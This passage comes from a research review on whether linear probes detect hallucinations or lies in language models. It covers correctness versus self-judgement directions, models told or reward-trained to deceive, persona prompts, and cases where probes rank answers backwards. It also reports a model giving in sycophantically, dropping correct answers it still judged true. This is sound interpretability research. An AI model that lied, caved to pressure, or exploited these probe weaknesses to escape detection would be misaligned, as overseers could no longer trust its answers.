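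This is strong evidence that such a probe does not need the writer's hidden states, but weak evidence about truth, because the observer can compare the answer with the passages. A false claim that the passages support would count as correct. When Rathmayr and colleagues instead trained probes on the correctness of answers given without passages, the AUROC on the same test fell to 0.642–0.723. These probes also differed in other ways, but the drop suggests that detecting unsupported claims and detecting wrong facts are different tasks.

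Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared observers with the writers' own states, which Rathmayr and colleagues had not done. They used answers from the same benchmark and tested how well each method found the first token of each hallucination. In their best setting, a 1.7-billion-parameter observer did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter writer's own states. The test contained only 57 such tokens and used one training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

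Tan and colleagues' comparison is more useful here because it tests world knowledge and covers errors that the writer repeats every time. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent science errors, a probe on the model's own states reached an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on two observer models with 3 billion parameters reached 0.81, and one on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B as the observer, the best combination of the writer and observer probes gave no weight to the writer's states.

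Different models often make different mistakes, which helps to explain this result. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If one model strongly but falsely associates Obama's birth with Chicago, another may associate it more strongly with Honolulu, and its hidden states can reflect the conflict.

### The signals left for hallucination probes

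Recall of stored associations is the best supported of the five signals in the opening table for questions of fact. It explains why probes detect wrong guesses easily but confident mistakes poorly. It also fits Luo and colleagues' finding that some probe predictions depend on information from the question and others on the answer alone. It doesn't explain why probes succeed on arithmetic, where the difficulty is in the calculation.

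The model's confidence in the words it produces remains a second source of the signal. Answer probability can detect many wrong guesses without access to hidden states, but probes outperform it on both of Tan and colleagues' kinds of error, so confidence cannot be the whole signal.

The probes may still detect, as a weaker signal, whether an answer is actually true. Tan and colleagues' results allow for this, but no experiment here varies only the truth of the answer while holding recall, confidence and the kind of question equal. The probes cannot be detecting an instruction to deceive in these datasets, because none of the models received one.

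The model's own judgement is harder to assess. A probe that reads it would, like one that reads recall, miss confident mistakes that the model takes to be true, but the model may not take all of its confident mistakes to be true. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly under direct prompts but wrongly when the prompt changed. They report rates of 9–43% for errors that a model makes with high certainty despite having the right answer. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not, which supports their method of distinguishing the two cases.

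An associated error could therefore be a false belief or a failure to use a true one. Cheang and colleagues' sorting cannot distinguish these because it measures only how much an answer depends on the person named. It does not measure whether the model would confirm the answer when asked, which Lu tested.

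## Correct answers a model rejects and wrong answers it endorses

A model usually confirms its correct answers when asked about them, so a probe trained to predict correctness might instead detect whether the model endorses an answer. Lu separates the two by testing probes only on correct answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses.

After each answer, Lu asks the model whether it believes the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Lu counts the answer as endorsed if "Yes" gets at least 70% of their combined probability, counts it as rejected if "Yes" gets at most 30%, and discards it otherwise. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the follow-up question appears, so it cannot be reading the "Yes" or "No" itself.

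| | Model endorses | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B, a rejected truth |
| Wrong answer | C, an endorsed error | D |

In Lu's example of an endorsed error, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether that answer is correct. In a case of a rejected correct answer, the model would answer 196 and then give "Yes" a probability of, say, 0.2. A probe that reads correctness should score 196 above 197, while one that reads the model's self-judgement should score 197 higher.

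### Splitting the usual direction in two

Let o be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Lu models the hidden state, measured from the overall average, as

x = αov + βsu + ηosw + noise

Here v is the direction associated with correctness, u is the direction associated with self-judgement, and α and β are their strengths. The term with w covers any effect that depends on the combination of the two. The average states in the four cells are then:

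| Cell | Average state |
|---|---|
| A | αv + βu + ηw |
| B | αv − βu − ηw |
| C | −αv + βu − ηw |
| D | −αv − βu + ηw |

Three directions follow from these averages:

- Self-judgement: [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2 = 2βu
- Correctness: [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2 = 2αv
- Mixed: μ_A − μ_D = 2αv + 2βu

The self-judgement direction comes from comparing answers the model endorses with equally correct answers it rejects. The correctness direction comes from comparing correct and wrong answers that received the same verdict from the model. A difference-of-means probe finds the mixed direction, which is the sum of these two, when correctness and self-judgement always agree in its training data.

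The average endorsed error minus the average rejected truth is 2βu − 2αv. On the mixed direction, their scores therefore differ by

(2αv + 2βu)·(2βu − 2αv) = 4β²|u|² − 4α²|v|²

If u and v have length 1, α is 1 and β is 2, the difference is 4 × 4 − 4 × 1 = 12, so the probe ranks wrong answers the model endorses above correct answers it rejects. The stronger component determines the ranking, as in the earlier case of negated statements.

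Real training data contain all four cells, which dilutes the self-judgement signal. If a model endorses a share p of its correct answers and a share q of its wrong ones, the ordinary difference between correct and wrong answers is 2αv + 2(p − q)βu, ignoring the combined term. On Lu's mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Self-judgement then has only 18% of its full weight, so one might expect a probe based on this difference to read mostly correctness.

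### Transfer between mathematics and films

Lu used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo 3 7B. The mathematics set had 5,549 problems with numeric answers, and the film set had 17,856 questions of the form "Who acted as [character] in the movie [movie]?" Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with both correct and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and kept the pair only if the model gave a clear verdict on both. Because of this pairing, detecting which questions are hard doesn't help a probe tell correct answers from wrong ones.

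This left 362 to 2,775 questions per model and subject. Lu computed each direction on one subject and applied it unchanged to the conflict cases (cells B and C) of the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over layers 40% to 80% of the way through each network. The correctness-only probe is the difference between correct and wrong answers, computed without self-judgement labels.

| Model | Trained on, tested on | Correctness-only probe: endorsed errors above rejected truths | Self-judgement direction: endorsed above rejected | Correctness direction: correct above wrong |
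|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films, maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths, films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Maths, films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
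| OLMo 3 7B | Films, maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness-only probe's labels recorded only whether answers were right, but in all eight transfers the probe ranks wrong answers the model endorses above correct answers the model rejects. This is the most important result for earlier work on hallucination, because many probes in that work used the same kind of labels.

Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so the correctness direction is ranking the answers backwards, not failing to transfer. In the conflict cases, every correct answer is one the model rejects, so an AUROC of 0.300 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.700 for self-judgement. After this conversion, the last column is mostly close to the other two, so all three directions seem to carry much the same signal between subjects.

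Lu repeated the test with the same directions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, inserting each answer letter as the model's reply and asking the model to judge it. Across 16 combinations of model, training subject and benchmark, the self-judgement direction scored 0.544–0.823 and the correctness direction scored 0.206–0.487. The models had not chosen these answers, so the test is closer to judging supplied text than to detecting a model's own mistakes.

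The self-judgement direction stayed ahead in all eight transfers between mathematics and films after Lu removed everything that answer probability and length could predict, so the result does not depend on the model's confidence as measured by the probability of its words. On the multiple-choice questions, Lu also replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, and averaged over both ways of assigning them. The self-judgement direction was still ahead in all 16 combinations, so the signal is not just a tendency to say "Yes". The evidence was weak in four of those combinations, where one model had only 13 rejected truths and another only four.

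### Why the correctness direction ranks answers backwards

In Lu's model, the correctness direction should contain no self-judgement, because it comes from comparing correct and incorrect answers that received the same verdict. But a "Yes" verdict can be weak or strong, and Lu's labels don't record which, so the direction may still contain some self-judgement.

Suppose hidden states contain only how strongly the model endorses an answer, with averages of 0.95 for endorsed correct answers (cell A), 0.85 for endorsed wrong answers (C), 0.15 for rejected correct answers (B) and 0.05 for rejected wrong answers (D). The correctness contrast is then [(0.95 − 0.85) + (0.15 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.1. Because this is positive, the "correctness" direction points towards stronger endorsement and ranks endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones. A model with no separate representation of correctness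 would therefore produce the reversal that Lu found. Comparing correct and wrong answers that received the same probability of "Yes" would test this explanation.

Lu's analysis of all four combinations of correctness and self-judgement also fits this. When self-judgement was held fixed, correct answers scored somewhat higher than wrong ones on both directions in every transfer. But self-judgement affected scores on the correctness direction two to four times as much as correctness did. In six of the eight transfers, correctness affected scores on the self-judgement direction more than scores on the correctness direction.

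The one clear exception is Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. When Lu trained and tested on different questions from that subject, the correctness direction reached an AUROC of 0.693 and the self-judgement direction reached 0.652. A single direction can't score above 0.5 on both labels in the conflict cases, so this model must have had two distinguishable signals for mathematics. The correctness direction didn't carry over to films, where it scored 0.222. In the other seven combinations of model and subject, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 even on its own subject.

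### How much the conflict cases can show

Lu's unusual sample includes only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it leaves out mistakes that a model repeats every time. In this sample, the models judged their own answers correctly only 55% to 75% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 55% of its correct mathematics answers and 72% of its correct film answers, whereas Qwen2.5-7B endorsed most of its mathematics answers whether they were right or wrong. Conflicts between a model's verdict and the correctness of its answer are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, where a probe that follows self-judgement can detect hallucinations reasonably well.

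Even on these questions, self-judgement partly predicts correctness. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its correct film answers and 41% of its wrong ones, so a probe that only reproduced the model's verdict would have an AUROC of 0.72 for correctness, which would look like evidence of a correctness signal.

The test also shows only which signal is stronger. The two labels are exact opposites in the conflict cases, so a direction with a strong self-judgement signal and a weak correctness signal looks the same as one with a slightly weaker self-judgement signal and no correctness signal. Lu computed directions only from differences between means, so logistic regression or a neural network might find a correctness signal that these directions missed. That signal would count against Lu's conclusion only if it also transferred.

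Lu did not steer the models along the directions, so there is no evidence that the models use them to reach their verdicts. Lu also did not instruct any model to deceive, so the data contain no lies.

### A shared direction for agreeing

The same researcher had already found some causal evidence with two colleagues in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025). They asked models whether they supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", then identified the direction along which the hidden states varied most. In Qwen2.5-14B, the hidden state's position along this direction at layer 28 of 48 had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

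Steering along the direction also changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines. It shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged claims about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", scores along the direction correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction computed from the alphabet task itself.

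That correlation overstates the similarity between the directions, which was 0.64. The model gives only two verdicts, so any two directions that separate them well will produce highly correlated scores. The measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, and asking for a verdict is known to change which direction a probe learns. "Agreement" may therefore be a better description of this signal than "truth".

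Lu and colleagues checked this by comparing how well scores in the alphabet task predicted the model's answer with how well they predicted the right answer. In seven of the eight models, the scores predicted the model's answer better. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the AUROC was 1.00 for the model's answers and 0.71 for the right ones.

The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, which answered only 78% of the questions correctly. The AUROC was 0.94 for its own answers and 0.999 for the right ones, so its hidden states contained the right answer more reliably than its replies did. This result comes from one model and 100 easy questions, but Lu's later study stopped at 14 billion parameters, so correctness might still become the stronger signal in larger models.

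Steering could also change the reasoning that a model wrote before its verdict. When the model was steered towards the wrong verdict on whether "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was right. Steering along this direction can therefore make a model endorse errors it would otherwise reject. Nobody has shown that this direction is the same as the one Lu later found at the end of an answer.

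### What a model says about its confidence

A "Yes" from the model might mean that it represents the answer as true, or only that it tends to stand by it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to distinguish these. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. The probability of the chosen option showed no such gap in models that answer without reasoning first.

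Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B, using hidden states from just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned the option to withhold it. One probe predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the first probe reached only 0.68, so most of this signal depends on the answer. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers, even after Kumaran removed the part of the steering direction shared with option probability.

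This fits Lu's results well but also makes them harder to interpret. A model that is ready to give a user an answer will probably also say it believes that answer. Lu concedes that the self-judgement labels cannot distinguish a model's commitment to an answer from its assessment of whether the answer is correct.

Miao and Ungar (2026) appear to have found the opposite in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the end of the question predicted how often the model would answer correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine below 0.04. They conclude that the model has an accurate internal estimate of its own accuracy but fails to report it.

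But their probe reads the hidden state before the model answers and compares different questions, so unlike Lu's it can succeed by recognizing difficulty. A model could represent a question's difficulty accurately and still not distinguish its correct answer from its incorrect one. The hidden states for the two directions also came from different prompts, one requesting a solution and the other a confidence rating, which alone could make the directions differ.

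The probe's estimate is still useful. When Miao and Ungar steered each confidence that Mistral 7B stated towards the probe's prediction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35 percentage points to 3.

### When a probe and a model's verdict come apart

If correctness probes read self-judgement, the two should change together during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured both, along with stated confidence and the likelihood of the answer's words, on 200 trivia questions. The probe learned to predict correctness from Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then stayed fixed while a user sent a follow-up message. Self-judgement was the probability that the model gave to its current answer being true. The table gives the average changes:

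| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Correctness probe | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

On the first answers, the probe, the likelihood and self-judgement had almost identical AUROCs for correctness, at about 0.85, while stated confidence had only 0.56. Those scores gave no sign that the first three signals could diverge.

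When the user only asked again and the model kept its wrong answer, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on questions the probe had not been trained on, while self-judgement hardly changed. Tran infers that the probe tracks the answer a model keeps rather than the truth. The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because a second reply may raise every score, including those of correct answers. The drop in the probe's AUROC to 0.65 after the user objected and suggested a wrong answer is better evidence, because a shift common to all answers would leave the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC for self-judgement stayed at 0.86.

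So at least one correctness probe does not simply reproduce the model's verdict. Unlike Lu's probe, Tran's reads the last layer and averages over all the answer's tokens, which may explain some of the disagreement. The rise on questions outside the training set also appeared in Llama 3 8B but not reliably in four other models.

In 30 cases in Tran's data, the model also dropped a correct answer after the user objected and suggested a wrong one. Self-judgement fell by 0.85 on average in these cases. The model apparently gave in without being persuaded, which is close to lying. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data had left this possibility open.

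### Predictions for lies, guesses and confident mistakes

A probe that reads a model's judgement of its own answers should catch lies but miss confident mistakes that the model endorses, which probably include many of the associated hallucinations in the previous section. Whether it flags a guess should depend on whether the model judges the guess correct. It should also wrongly flag correct answers that the model rejects, which are neither lies nor mistakes.

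Lie detection would then look easier than hallucination detection even if both used the same signal. If a probe reproduces the model's verdict perfectly, and the model endorses all its correct answers and a share e of its errors, the probe's AUROC is 1 − e/2. For lies, e is 0 and the AUROC is 1. For wrong answers, e was 75% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and 9% for Qwen2.5-14B on films, which would give AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.95. Two hallucination studies could therefore report very different results from the same kind of probe, depending on how often their models endorse their errors.

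A lie probe that reads self-judgement should flag the wrong answers in cell D but not those in cell C. A hallucination probe that reads self-judgement should detect lies even if it was trained on none, and should detect them better than endorsed errors. A probe that reads correctness should flag lies and the wrong answers in both cells.

A model instructed to maintain a lie may answer "Yes" when asked whether it believes what it said, so the label for what it believes has to come from a separate conversation without that instruction.

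## What lie probes follow when a model is told to lie or play a role

Suppose a model knows that Tokyo is in Japan, but a prompt tells it to judge the statement "Tokyo is in Japan" incorrectly. A probe might then follow either the truth of the statement or the answer the prompt calls for, "False". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* had models judge statements as "True" or "False" under three prompts. The honest prompt asked for a correct assessment, the neutral one asked for an assessment, and the dishonest one told the model to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly.

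On affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest and neutral prompts to 10% under the dishonest one, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral 7B mostly did not follow the instruction to lie and was still right 92% of the time. Llama followed the instruction less often on negated statements, getting 32% of them right when full compliance would have meant 0%. The internal analysis covers only Llama and Gemma.

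### What the instruction changes

To find where the prompts make a difference, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state just before the answer into features. They averaged each feature over the statements in a dataset and compared the averages between prompts. The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same averages at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. More than 80% of the features active under either prompt were active under both. When the researchers compared the honest and dishonest prompts, both measures fell sharply from layer 10 to layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers. The honest and dishonest averages were furthest apart at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma.

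This measure can't establish the "flip" in the title, because each average mixes true and false statements. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of both, with true statements at +1 along some axis and false ones at −1. If the instruction to lie swapped them, the average would be 0 before and after, and the measure would show no change. If the instruction instead moved every state by 3, true statements would still be above false ones, but the measure would show a large shift. The change in layers 10 to 16 therefore shows that the model represents the instruction, but the instruction may not change how the model represents truth. Such a shift may be why ordinary truth probes failed on Ying and colleagues' dishonest-instruction data.

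The researchers also trained probes to predict the answer each prompt called for. At layer 16 of Llama, a probe built with Bürger and colleagues' method was 83% accurate under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the dishonest one. In Gemma, accuracy fell from 87% at layer 24 to 75% at layer 32 under the dishonest prompt but stayed around 86% under the honest one.

The paper concludes that the factual signal must survive the instruction to lie, because one boundary predicts the required answer under all three prompts. But it uses a separate probe for each prompt, which gives three boundaries. Under the dishonest prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so swapping the labels turns a probe for one into an equally accurate probe for the other. The probes work, so the signal does survive in some form. Determining whether it represents the truth or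 the required answer would require running a probe trained on the honest prompt, unchanged, under the dishonest one.

### One set of labels with two meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that kind of test. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter that stands for 0 or 1, and the prompt assigns new letters every round, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter goes with which bit.

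| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In the ally rounds, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained on those rounds gets the same labels for "truth" and "required answer", and its training can't settle which of the two it has learned. The paper's term for this is perfect aliasing. In the rival rounds, the columns are opposites, so, as in Lu's conflict cases, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer. The 0.1 therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

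The clearest case is a Gemma 2 9B model that learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival rounds. Probes trained to predict the true bit in both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The ally-trained probes worked well in the middle of the network and began to fail only around layers 24 to 26 of 42, where one would expect the model to be preparing its answer.

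The probes trained on both kinds of round had an advantage in this comparison because they had about twice as many examples, including labeled lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught lying. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probes might have read a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit from the number of items in two queues and a rule for comparing them. The new probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay makes simple copying unlikely, but no model lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't repeat the main result.

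The same training recipe can produce an ally-trained probe that follows the truth in one model and the required answer in another. Two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave every rival the same bit whatever the secret was, after similar training. The coming answer in those rounds therefore carries no information about the truth, and a probe that read only the answer should score about 0.5. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

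### How often an instruction and a lie coincide

Many lie probes train on pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, and use the instruction as the label. If half the replies follow each instruction, the label matches what the model actually did at a rate of

agreement = ½ [(1 − h) + d]

where h is the share of lies under the honest instruction and d is the share under the deceptive one. The formula applies to questions with two possible answers where the deceptive instruction really does call for a false one.

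A probe that detects only whether a model was told to lie can look like a good lie detector. Suppose a model lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 90% of the time under deceptive ones. In 1,000 replies split evenly between the two, 25 are lies told under honest instructions and 50 are true answers given under deceptive ones. The probe gets those 75 wrong and the other 925 right, so its accuracy is ½ × (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.925. Only the 75 errors distinguish it from a probe that detects lying.

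Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B always obeyed a plain instruction to deceive, so the label for whether the model was told to lie agreed with the label for whether it lied in 100% of cases, and no amount of data could have separated the two. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 12% of cases under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of cases.

When the study varied the wording of the deceptive instruction, two wordings produced enough disobedient replies for a test. Probes trained to recognize the instruction had an AUROC for separating lies from true answers of 0.607 with one wording and 0.080 with the other, so they had evidently not learned a stable signal of lying.

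### New probes and frozen probes

Training a new probe for each prompt can create apparent differences between prompts that don't exist in the model. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When it trained a new probe on the ally rounds for each of 14 wordings, the AUROCs for truth in the rival rounds ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The lowest values make some wordings appear to invert the model's representation of truth.

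A frozen probe, trained under one reference wording and applied unchanged to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rounds, although both had classified every held-out ally round correctly. The hidden states were the same, so the difference in scores came entirely from the probes.

This is a reason to be cautious about any study that retrains its probes for each condition. Cooney and colleagues retrained theirs for the models they fine-tuned to lie, so the same cause could explain part of the drop they found.

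Freezing a probe isn't always the better choice. When the study applied probes trained on stated bits to the version with the queues, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model, while new probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the representation has changed, and a new probe can fail because it has learned something else. Reporting both results makes it easier to tell these cases apart.

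### Eight probes and a flat-earther

In role-play, a model may give a false answer that its character believes is true. Von Klinski and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer 1,486 yes/no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts describe the character without telling the model how to answer.

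In this test, a reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, because a user who reads that the Earth is flat gets the same misinformation whether or not the model is in character. But an actor on a stage isn't lying, so when a model plays a flat-earther, a probe that detects no deception may be correct. A low score shows that a probe doesn't follow the assistant's beliefs, and whether that is a fault depends on what the probe is for.

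In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it. All the false replies therefore followed a persona prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. In the second test, the researchers put both the assistant's and the character's replies after the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for ranking correct replies above false ones. The first two rows are versions of one earlier probe.

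| What the probe learned to tell apart | Llama, original prompts | Llama, persona prompt for both | Gemma 4, persona prompt for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.215 |
| True facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions (the Apollo probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.607 |
| True facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.547 |
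| Honest and deceptive replies in role-play with an incentive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.838 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" after honest and false replies (Did-You-Lie) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.171 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.955 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.916 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.471 |
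| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

The most robust earlier probe was trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt. Its honest and dishonest examples share the same prompt, so the probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes, whose training prompts differ between honest and dishonest examples, fell below chance on Llama.

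Inserting replies the model wouldn't have written under that prompt is not the main problem. When the researchers put both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt instead, Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 on Llama.

To see what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets in which truth runs against some other property:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, until the model considers a wrong answer far more probable than a right one.
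- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may or may not agree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets, and the reply to "What is 7+6?" is either "(13)" or "[11]".

Compliance lowered the scores most. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.032 and 0.393, so they usually rated the wrong answer in the correct brackets as more truthful. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe was the exception. It scored 0.956 here but ranked answers almost perfectly backwards on persona belief.

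This result is easy to understand for probes trained on contrasting instructions. It is more surprising for the probe trained on plain true and false statements, which scored 0.070 even though its training data contained no instructions. The model may represent "correct" and "as requested" in similar ways, much as Lu, Song and Wang found a shared direction for agreeing. Or the probe may behave erratically on chat text, which was also absent from its training data.

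These three properties don't explain every result. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.990 on all three sets but only 0.171 with personas. It reads the model's answer to "did you lie?". A model playing a flat-earther may well deny lying after saying that the Earth is flat, and admit to lying when the inserted reply says that it is round. This would explain the reversal, but the researchers did not test it.

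Their own probe is trained on simple statements like those in the first two rows, plus questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. One prompt tells the model always to say "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as the honest one, so the honest answer disobeys the instruction. For Llama, adding such questions raised the AUROC under the persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975 and the score on the compliance set from 0.105 to 1.000, although the questions covered no new subject matter. This method is much the same as training on allies and rivals together.

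The new probe was weakest on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Differences in tone between the personas may make the test easier. The assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" for the Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist finds it "obvious" that the government faked it. The probe wasn't trained on such language, but the wording could still shift hidden states along the probe's direction.

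### Whether the answer depends on the truth direction

A probe's reading can change with the persona a model adopts even if what the probe measures does not affect the model's answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

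Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the hidden states, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods the model endorsed by 60 percentage points, a 13% reduction would still leave an increase of 52 points. A probe placed where the model gives its answer produced scores that had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning instilled the persona.

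Ghosh is rightly more confident of the effect than of the mechanism. The attempts to count deception directions showed that removing a few linear directions can leave much of the same information in the hidden states, so the remaining information about truth could still influence the answer.

The secret-bit game gave a similar result, however. In one steering test with rivals and a true bit of 1, steering along the direction trained only on allies varied the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both allies and rivals varied it only between 37% and 52%, although it was the better truth probe.

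### Belief, speaker or coming answer

When a probe rates a character's false claim as true, the model's belief may have changed, the probe may be tracking what is true from the character's point of view, or it may be tracking the answer the model is about to give.

A change of belief is the least likely explanation. If the flat-earther prompt had replaced what the model takes to be true, von Klinski and colleagues' probe, which was trained on cities and Spanish words, should not recover the assistant's view as well as it does. Ghosh's result also counts against it, because if a changed belief had driven the answers, removing the truth directions should have greatly weakened its effect. Neither argument is conclusive, because a model could store the accepted answer as "what an assistant would say" without treating it as true.

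The failures at the last layer of the reward-trained Gemma model are explained quite well if the probe tracks the answer the model is about to give. This can't explain the persona results in the same way, because there the reply is already complete. Did-You-Lie's results on Llama count against another explanation, that a probe compares the reply with the one the model would have preferred. It scored 1.000 on the likelihood set, where the model strongly preferred the wrong answer, and still failed with personas.

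Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested more directly whether probes track truth for the speaker. They gave models historical personas and compared false claims that people in the persona's era believed with false claims on the same topics that those people did not believe. A probe that tracks present-day truth should score both kinds alike. The probes scored the period beliefs as less false, so they at least partly track truth for the speaker.

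The direction for "what the persona would say" was nearly at right angles to the truth probe, which suggests that the two are mostly separate. However, probes with low ordinary cosine similarity can still give similar scores. To the extent that a probe depends on who is speaking, it could flag "the Earth is flat" as a lie when the assistant says it but not when a flat-earther persona does.

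## Experiments that compare hallucinations and lies directly

No published study appears to have compared one fixed probe's scores on correct answers, wrong guesses, confident mistakes and lies to the same questions. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether lie probes and hallucination probes read the same signal.

Lie datasets usually leave out honest mistakes on purpose. For their role-play test, von Klinski and colleagues asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and dropped the questions it got wrong, as Cooney and colleagues did with theirs. This filtering makes the lie label more reliable, but on such data a probe that flags every false statement scores as well as one that flags only lies. Hallucination datasets, conversely, contain no lies. Several experiments still come close enough to a direct comparison to be useful.

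### Lies and mistakes in the same model

*Can LLMs Lie?* defines the hallucination rate as one minus the probability of a correct answer under an ordinary prompt. The lying rate is the same quantity under a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 when asked for the capital of Australia, and 0.05 when told to lie. Its hallucination rate is then 0.05 and its lying rate is 0.95. The lying rate also counts mistakes the model would have made anyway, so it only makes sense for questions the model can answer.

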